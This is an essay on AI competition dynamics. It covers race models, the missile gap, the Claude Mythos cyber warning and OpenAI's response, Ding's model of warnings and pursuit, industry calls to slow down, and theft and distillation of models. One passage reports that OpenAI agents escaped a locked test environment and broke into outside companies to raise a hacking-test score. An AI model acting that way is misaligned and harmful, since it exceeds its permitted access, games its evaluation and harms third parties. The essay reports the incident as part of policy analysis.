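The claim that rivals who are far apart "compete less" also needs qualifying. In a race without luck, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 never chooses a safety level above 0.1, however far behind it is. It is harmless only because it always loses and in this model only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, it rises under all three conditions. This is because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and so is less cautious, and because the loser is usually the more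 reckless state.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

AI companies know a fair amount about their own capability, so the useful comparison is between a race in which each company knows only its own capability and one in which it also knows its rivals'. The real situation is in between, because companies publish test results for the models they release but say much less about the ones they are still developing.

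The race models compare races in which everyone can see rivals' progress with races in which nobody can, so they don't directly show the effect of a one-sided disclosure such as a public warning. OpenAI's August post gave its competitors some information about Astra but gave OpenAI none about their models. A competitor that found it was level with OpenAI might have been tempted to cut corners, while OpenAI, not knowing this, would have had no new reason to respond.

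They also fix each side's capability in advance, so a state can go faster only by being less careful, not by hiring more people or buying more computers. For an AI company that learns it is behind, the obvious response is to try to catch up, and Ding models this choice.

It remains hardest to judge how decisive AI development is. In a plain-language summary of their research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that the leading AI companies regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety research, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. They think this happened because progress was so uncertain that cutting corners wasn't worth the risk. That is plausible, though companies may also invest in safety because customers want reliable products or their researchers insist on it.

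Decisiveness can change as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that the race had become more decisive, and they suggest treating officials' confidence in rapid progress as a sign of high decisiveness. By that test, AI development has probably become more decisive since 2023, when Emery-Xu and colleagues could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away.

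But leads in AI have often been short, as when DeepSeek roughly matched o1 within four months, and a company that comes second can still sell its models. It therefore loses little by coming second, which counts as low enmity in the model even if the companies dislike each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that states seldom take great risks to build the next generation of fighter jets first, because the loser is only slightly worse off. This would no longer hold if a company expected its models to speed up its own research so much that a small lead would keep growing. I think which of these models applies depends more on that expectation than on anything in a particular warning.

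Most of these results also concern only two competitors, and the AI race has more. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every extra team adds danger when capabilities are public. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

Some experimental evidence counts against the idea that laggards relax. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. We can't infer from a game like this how a company's board would behave, but the result suggests that seeing a rival pull ahead by taking risks can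 make people take more risks themselves. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to change their views too much because of any one model, including their own.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

Developers may care less about a rival's exact capability than about whether the rival would slow down if they did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which advances until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other stopped too.

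If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past a definite point. If the news is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the rival may still cause a disaster. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. In the paper's numerical example, however, the delay has to average more than 15 years (if the rates are annual), which is far longer than any AI company could hide a halt.

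Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is very low, both firms race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, speeding up news can make it harder for firms to stop before making it easier. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, rational firms can still stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather continue until it sees that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

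Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, they can keep pace with safety research because each knows that the other would respond to its going faster by racing.

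Secrecy weakens that threat. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. A public warning is a poor substitute for such evaluators. OpenAI's August post said that the company had paused some of its work on Astra, but competitors had no obvious way to check.

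### The missile gap

Ignorance of a rival's progress has driven weapons programmes. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb partly because it feared Soviet work it could not see. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 as their main example of the danger of private information.

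In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", meaning intercontinental ballistic missiles that could reach the United States. Soviet leaders hoped that the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete, and would give way on foreign policy. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4, the United States had 40.

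Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States behaved like a state that has private information, believes it is weak, and therefore takes risks. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its real strength.

The case fits their model less well than this suggests. The Air Force thought it knew roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, and it believed the United States was far behind. In the model, a state that knows it is far behind competes less, but the United States competed harder. A more likely explanation is that coming second was still worth a great deal, since missiles can deter an enemy that has more of them.

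The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Programmes that began during the scare probably explain part of this build-up, but ignorance of Soviet numbers can't explain all of it. The missile counts also don't show whether either side took fewer precautions, which is what the model is about.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile gap with the space race, which they say began because the Soviet Union openly showed that it was slightly ahead. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States launched its own about four months later. But the rocket that carried Sputnik was a modified intercontinental missile, so the launch also made Khrushchev's boasts more believable. The two cases therefore overlap too much to show the separate effects of secrecy and openness.

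The missile gap is better evidence about exaggeration than about accurate disclosure. Khrushchev made public claims about Soviet missiles that nobody could check, and the United States responded by building more weapons. An AI company that overstated a dangerous capability to impress customers could have a similar effect on its competitors. An accurate count of Soviet missiles might have calmed the Americans, but Khrushchev had little reason to publish one when he had 4 missiles and they had 40.

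## When a safety warning leads a competitor to speed up

Khrushchev wanted his rivals to believe he was ahead. A developer that publishes a dangerous capability finding may not want that, but competitors can still take the warning as a sign of progress. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks at first like an example, because OpenAI released a model with similar hacking ability about two weeks later.

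### What Anthropic announced and what it withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw.

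Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. It gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could start fixing flaws. It published technical details only for flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

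Anthropic was more open about performance, publishing benchmark scores that put Mythos Preview well ahead of its next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to release a comparable model in six to 18 months.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the best outside estimate of how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview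 was a big advance at finding flaws. Partners reported many more flaws after they got the model, but they were also spending far more on looking for them.

### What OpenAI had already planned

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security specialists more capable and less restricted models. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Willison (2026) interpreted the new model as "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

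But OpenAI had promised a programme of this kind on 10 December 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), and launched it on 5 February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day, the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 9 April OpenAI was finalising a security product for a small set of partners. Two days is very little time to train and test a new version of a model, so OpenAI had almost certainly started before 7 April. Anthropic's news could still have affected the timing or size of the expansion.

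It is also possible that OpenAI was responding to something earlier. The Information reported on 1 April that in late March Anthropic had accidentally published a blog post containing details of Mythos. Many of Anthropic's partners had also been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, and one of the partners was Google, which develops competing models. Competitors therefore knew about Mythos before 7 April.

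GPT-5.5 looks more like a case of catching up. OpenAI released it around 23 April, and a week later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten, and no model before that had completed the attack. Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

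Yet OpenAI had finished the long first stage of GPT-5.5's training in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff to expect the model, then codenamed Spud, in "a few weeks", and it arrived on that schedule. OpenAI was shutting down its video app, Sora, to free up computing power for Spud and other priorities. If OpenAI had made that decision a month later, it would have looked like a clear example of pursuing a competitor. Olson's (2026) column *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, published in the first hours of 7 April, already argued that everything depended on Spud.

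GPT-5.5 also hadn't caught up as fully as the first results suggested. Many early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview.

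A decision made in April could have affected Astra, the OpenAI model that reached the Critical threshold in August. But OpenAI had said on 14 April that it was preparing for "increasingly more capable models" over the next few months, and progress was already speeding up. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, the institute had shortened its estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

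The public record doesn't establish that Anthropic's warning made OpenAI speed up, and Ding reaches the same conclusion. The record doesn't rule it out either. Even OpenAI's internal schedules might not settle the question, because a change in them could be a response to the warning, the benchmark scores published with it, or both.

The announcement did prompt an argument about access. Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and said OpenAI would err on the side of broader release. OpenAI's action plan for cybersecurity, which TechInformed describes, rejected both unrestricted release and restricting the strongest tools to a few selected organisations. Competition over how many people get access could spread a capability further even if research doesn't speed up. By September, however, OpenAI was limiting Astra's most advanced hacking features to a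 small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### A model of warning and pursuit

Ding's model leaves out benchmark scores altogether and considers what a rival can learn from the bare fact that a developer chose to warn.

One of two rival laboratories has tested its system and knows whether the test found a dangerous capability and whether its own research has reached an advanced stage. If the test found a danger, the laboratory can publish proof or stay silent. It cannot fake a finding. A warning proves only that the danger exists, and includes no method or performance figures. Defenders who read it take some protective step, such as patching vulnerable software. The rival laboratory then either keeps to its schedule or starts its next effort earlier.

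A laboratory's safety warning gives its rival a reason to be careful, because the rival now knows the danger is real and an accident would hurt both laboratories. But the warning also suggests that the first laboratory is advanced, which gives the rival a reason to hurry, since catching up is worth more when the lead is valuable.

In Ding's numerical example, hurrying gains the rival 10 if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Hurrying costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. After a warning, then, it pays only if the chance that the first laboratory is advanced is at least 60%, since 60% of 10 is 6. In general, this threshold is

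*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*_L) / (*v*_H − *v*_L)

where *v*_H and *v*_L are the gains from hurrying against an advanced and a less advanced laboratory, *c* is the ordinary cost of hurrying and *h* is the extra cost once the danger is certain. If *q* is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories, warnings sometimes lead to pursuit when *q* is greater than *u*, and never do otherwise. In the example *q* is 70%, so they sometimes do.

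Advanced laboratories know this, and they have more to lose from pursuit. In the example, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses only 1. Both get the same return from warning, which is the protection that defenders provide plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Both also have to verify the finding and remove sensitive details, at a cost that varies at random between 0 and 12. With the same evidence of danger and the same cost of preparing the warning, a less advanced laboratory may therefore warn when an advanced one would keep quiet.

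Suppose the return from warning is 4. If the rival never hurried, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and the rival would do better to hurry. If the rival always hurried, advanced laboratories would warn only when the cost was below 1, and others when it was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44% of warnings, and the rival would do better not to hurry. In equilibrium, the rival hurries after 60.6% of warnings, which keeps the advanced share at 60%, where the rival does equally well whether or not it hurries.

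Companies don't set their training schedules at random, but Ding shows that a similar pattern emerges if rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up. A warning then leads some rivals to speed up but not others.

The example assumes that defenders' precautions cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and that a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. A warning therefore makes an accident less likely if the chance of pursuit is below 75%. The table shows what happens as the return rises. Its second and third columns count only laboratories that have a dangerous finding to report.

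| Return from warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings that lead to pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (safest) | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

At a return of 7, enough advanced laboratories issue warnings that the rival does best to hurry whenever it hears one, and warnings make accidents more likely. All the changes in accident risk are small compared with the overall risk of 3.6%, mainly because only a fifth of projects have a dangerous finding and most of those don't disclose it.

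A moderate reward helps because it draws out warnings that laboratories would otherwise withhold. A larger reward draws out more warnings but also makes each one more likely to provoke the rival. Someone who monitored only the published warnings could easily miss this effect, because every warning would still be genuine and the share from advanced laboratories would rise only from 60% to 61%.

The same reasoning is an argument against compulsory publication. If a law made every laboratory publish its dangerous findings, 70% of the published findings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would always speed up. With the example's figures, accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points, more than in any row of the table.

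### Adding a confidential channel

Ding also considers a laboratory that can choose between a public warning and a confidential report, which goes to selected defenders and is never seen by the rival. The report reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. It is worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for a public warning.

An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 to avoid the risk of losing 3, which is worthwhile if the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If the chance were higher, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, only less advanced ones would warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to hurry. If it were lower, every advanced laboratory would warn in public, and the rival would want to hurry again. So pursuit follows 8.3% of public warnings, down from 60.6%. Both kinds of laboratory report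 more of what they find, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 points.

This result depends on both kinds of report earning the same outside reward. Of the return of 4, 0.75 comes from the laboratory's own interest in avoiding an accident and 3.25 from the reward. If the reward were publicity, a confidential report would earn none of it and be worth only 0.5. By Ding's formula, no laboratory would then use the channel, and pursuit would stay at 60.6%. A government that wanted confidential reports would have to replace the publicity with another reward, perhaps legal protection.

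In the model, the confidential channel also never leaks, whereas news of Mythos got out in March through Anthropic's own mistake. Anthropic's selected defenders also included a competitor, Google, which would have been hard to leave out because it makes one of the main browsers that needed fixing.

### Why an unrewarded warning is reassuring

In Ding's model, warnings that laboratories make voluntarily and without outside reward always lower the overall risk, however strongly rivals respond. A laboratory gains from such a warning only because it makes an accident less likely, and an accident would hurt the laboratory too. Since the laboratory must also pay for the report and risk losing its lead, it issues a warning only if it expects accident risk to fall even after the rival reacts.

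Such warnings are rare, though. In the example, laboratories would publish only about 4% of their dangerous findings. In a second possible outcome, nobody warns because each laboratory expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding argues that this silence would be unstable, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by breaking it.

The argument also assumes that the laboratory bears a fair share of the harm. Ding points out that a company might issue a warning to protect its own users even though the warning would lead a competitor to speed up and endanger other people. Most real warnings also bring the company some reward. For example, after providing up to $100 million of free use, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview.

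Ding chose the example's numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured the real ones. Small changes to them can greatly change the results. If the confirmed danger cost the rival 4 instead of 3, the threshold *u* would rise to 70% and pursuit would disappear. The 60.6% and 8.3% figures are therefore not estimates of how OpenAI or anyone else behaves. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy, because under several different assumptions about costs and rivals, Ding still finds that advanced laboratories keep quiet more often and that rewards increase both warnings and pursuit.

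The Mythos announcement doesn't quite fit the model because Anthropic published Mythos's benchmark scores. A rival that can see the first laboratory is advanced doesn't need to infer it, and in the example it would always speed up. Knowing this, an advanced laboratory would publish only if it valued the warning highly. Anthropic evidently did, but we can't tell from this whether it cared more about the defenders or the publicity.

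### When a warning holds a rival back

A warning could also lead competitors to pause or cut back. Ding's model leaves this out. The rival in it can only keep to its schedule or speed up, so it doesn't slow down even if it cares more about the danger than about catching up. Altman's behaviour in 2026 suggests that hearing about a danger from a competitor may not be enough to make a company slow down. In April he dismissed Anthropic's warning as marketing. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He was describing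 his own company's accident, so this is weak evidence about how a rival's warning would affect him.

News of a laboratory's progress can also discourage a competitor if the lead looks too big to overcome. The competitor then gains less by hurrying against an advanced laboratory than against a less advanced one, so by Ding's reasoning the news would slow it down. Ding cites models by Kocourek and Kováč and by Shao and colleagues in which firms announce breakthroughs to discourage competitors. Few people thought Anthropic's lead was too big to overcome. On the day of the announcement, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that a similar model was only weeks or months away.

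Foreign governments also read Anthropic's announcement, in which the company said that the new hacking abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Officials in other countries could reasonably have taken this as a reason to hurry. Fortune reported ten days later that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had drawn a different conclusion from the announcement, saying that Mythos's capabilities required urgent international cooperation.

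### The July letter and the September call

Bengio's reaction suggests that warnings could, at best, build support for developers to slow down together. A developer can hardly agree to hold back because of a danger it doesn't know about. Developers could share such findings privately, and OpenAI says it already works with competitors on possible threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But private talks would not involve employees, voters or legislators, whose pressure may be needed to get companies and governments to agree.

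On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

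The letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Zvi, 2026), signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and are approximate, but support was clearly much higher at Anthropic than at Google.

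Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay that called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all said they agreed that development should slow. So at least one very public warning led competitors to endorse caution, one of whom had mocked Anthropic's warning in April.

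Claims that warnings produce restraint should meet the same standard of proof as claims that they produce races, and the evidence for them is no better. The July letter was mainly about competition between companies and about AI systems that speed up AI research, and neither concern depended on Anthropic's announcement about software flaws. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, which probably alarmed AI researchers more than anything published in April. Amodei's essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Pachocki had already said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, in a statement that Sloan (2026) quoted in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September.

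By then OpenAI also had its own findings about Astra to worry about. Altman may have changed his tone because Anthropic's warning gradually persuaded him, but OpenAI's own findings would explain the change at least as well.

Agreeing with the essay also didn't commit anyone to act. Every developer can want a general slowdown and still prefer to keep going if the others do, which is why Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI released Astra nine days before Altman endorsed Amodei's call, and had begun training a stronger model the week before that. Amodei proposed independent auditors, who might also be able to confirm that a rival had slowed down. The US government, whose help the July letter had requested, was not obviously receptive. The Times of Israel's report on the September call also quoted President Trump complaining that "very negative forces" were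 exaggerating the dangers.

The letter and the essay show that a warning can change what competitors are willing to say in public. This has some value, because a chief executive who has endorsed a slowdown will find it harder to argue against a law requiring one.

### Warnings as advertising

Altman made his complaint about "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview with the journalist Ashlee Vance two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who announces that they have built a bomb and then adds, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The figure was a little unfair, since Anthropic had offered to give away roughly that much use of the model. But free use is also a well-known way to win customers. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares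 to the public, and a model described as too dangerous to release may seem valuable to investors.

Altman's remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI privately believed. He had reasons to belittle a competitor's product, and OpenAI had issued a similar warning about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, along with $10 million in credits for defenders. A company could publicly call a rival's announcement hype while quietly bringing forward its own training run.

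Others were sceptical too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction to Mythos "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A critic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, objected that Anthropic was boasting about a model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarming video about the announcement, later put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50%, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

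Some of the evidence supports them. The security company AISLE found that some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily tested piece of networking software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks, and Epoch AI judged the advance in building attacks to be real. Anthropic's claim that the model could exploit flaws unusually well has held up better than the impression that nothing else could have found them.

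Such disputes can't arise in Ding's model, because a laboratory can only publish proof. Real announcements mix findings that outsiders can check, such as a patched flaw, with claims they can't, such as how much human help the model needed. A laboratory benefits from a frightening announcement immediately, but a correction may take months. Epoch AI's review came out nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and a less restricted version for security specialists.

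Developers that are behind would probably overstate their capabilities most often, because they have less of a lead to lose if a rival speeds up and more to gain from being thought dangerous. If a rival believed them, it would be chasing progress that hadn't happened, much as the United States did in the missile gap. If competitors learned to discount all warnings, they would speed up less in response, but defenders would presumably learn to discount them too and be slower to act on a true one.

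Independent testing makes it riskier for a developer to exaggerate what its model can do. The AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and had run the same kinds of tests on other models since 2023, so it could compare them directly. But it depended on Anthropic for that access, and a developer that wanted to exaggerate would have good reason to refuse it.

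## Whether publicity invites theft and sabotage

A competitor that believes a warning can try to steal the model instead of building its own. Foreign intelligence services and criminals may also try to steal it. But an announcement causes a theft only if it changes what one of them decides to do.

An attacker has to know that something worth stealing exists and who has it. It can then weigh the value of the target, multiplied by the chance of getting it, against the expense and risk of an attack. An announcement can raise the attacker's estimate of the value. It usually adds little about whom to attack, because the leading AI companies are famous and sell access to their models. The chance of success depends mostly on the company's security, which the company can tighten before or when it makes the announcement, as OpenAI did with Astra.

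### What a thief could take

The most obvious target is a model's weights. In a 2024 report on how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND called them "the crown jewels". A thief with enough computers could run a stolen model immediately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

Training methods can be worth even more, because a thief can use them in every model it builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole a year's worth of improvements could get the same performance from about a third of the computing power. Using the methods would still take data, engineers and many chips, so an extortion gang could do little with them except sell them.

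The finding may also be worth stealing. In April Anthropic held the details of thousands of software flaws, many of them still unpatched, and an attacker with that list wouldn't have needed Mythos Preview. Such a list is also easier to smuggle out than a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about training methods, point out that short, simple secrets are the hardest to protect because one person can memorise them. This applies at least as well to a software flaw or a mathematical weakness in a code.

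Finally, a competitor can copy a model's behaviour without breaking into anything. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it to someone else's model by sending it millions of prompts, but only with access to the model. Announcing a model without releasing it therefore does very little to help competitors distill it. However, if the developer also announces that the model has found thousands of flaws, thieves have a reason to look for the list of them.

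### What protection each attacker calls for

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each one. The resource figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
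| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders at level 3 with crime syndicates because, although insiders have far less money, they start with access, and stopping them takes a similar investment. A developer worried about criminals or a commercial rival's spies therefore needs level 3, and one worried about a foreign intelligence service needs level 4 or 5. RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

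RAND estimates that the strongest states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. Which kind a state uses depends largely on how much it wants what the target has, so publicity could matter. A leading AI company would probably be among the first hundred targets even if it announced nothing, but a frightening announcement could make it one of the few top-priority targets.

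Suppose a state values a company's weights at $500 million before an announcement and $2 billion after it. A standard operation costs $10 million and succeeds 90% of the time against level 3 security, 5% against level 4 and 1% against level 5. A top-priority operation costs $1 billion and succeeds 100%, 90% and 20% of the time against those same levels. The state picks whichever operation has the higher expected profit, and tries only once because defences that stopped one operation would probably stop another like it.

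| Company's security | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | Standard operation, 90% chance of theft | Standard operation, 90% |
| Level 4 | Standard operation, 5% | Top-priority operation, 90% |
| Level 5 | No attack | Standard operation, 1% |

At level 4, a top-priority operation would lose the state $550 million on average before the announcement and gain it $800 million afterwards. At level 3, the state has no reason to spend more, because the cheap operation already works. The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that publicity matters most to a company whose security can stop routine espionage but not a state's best effort.

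Few companies seem to have reached that point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that spying on most AI companies would take only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers could probably start work on level 3 now. Protecting training methods at level 4 or 5 might require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need a government's help. If most developers are at level 3 or below, an announcement hardly affects whether a determined state can steal from them, though it may affect how soon the state tries. The case for keeping quiet would become stronger if their security improved to level 4.

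### Distillation campaigns

American companies have documented distillation far better than any other kind of copying. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and disguised the distillers' prompts by mixing them with ordinary customers' prompts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which gave DeepSeek examples of reasoning to train on.

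EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reproduces a second set of figures that Anthropic published in September. The table counts the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each developer.

| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
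| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure given |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |

DeepSeek allegedly sent about 80 times as many prompts in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign Anthropic described in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the periods differ too much to establish a trend.

MiniMax's distillation campaign is the clearest sign that distillers follow the news. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But a release gives distillers access to a model as well as news of it, so this shows little about how they would respond to a warning about a model they can't use.

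The dates also count against publicity as the original cause. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) dated the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, well over a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It named six companies and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied, so the companies were evidently interested in every leading American model.

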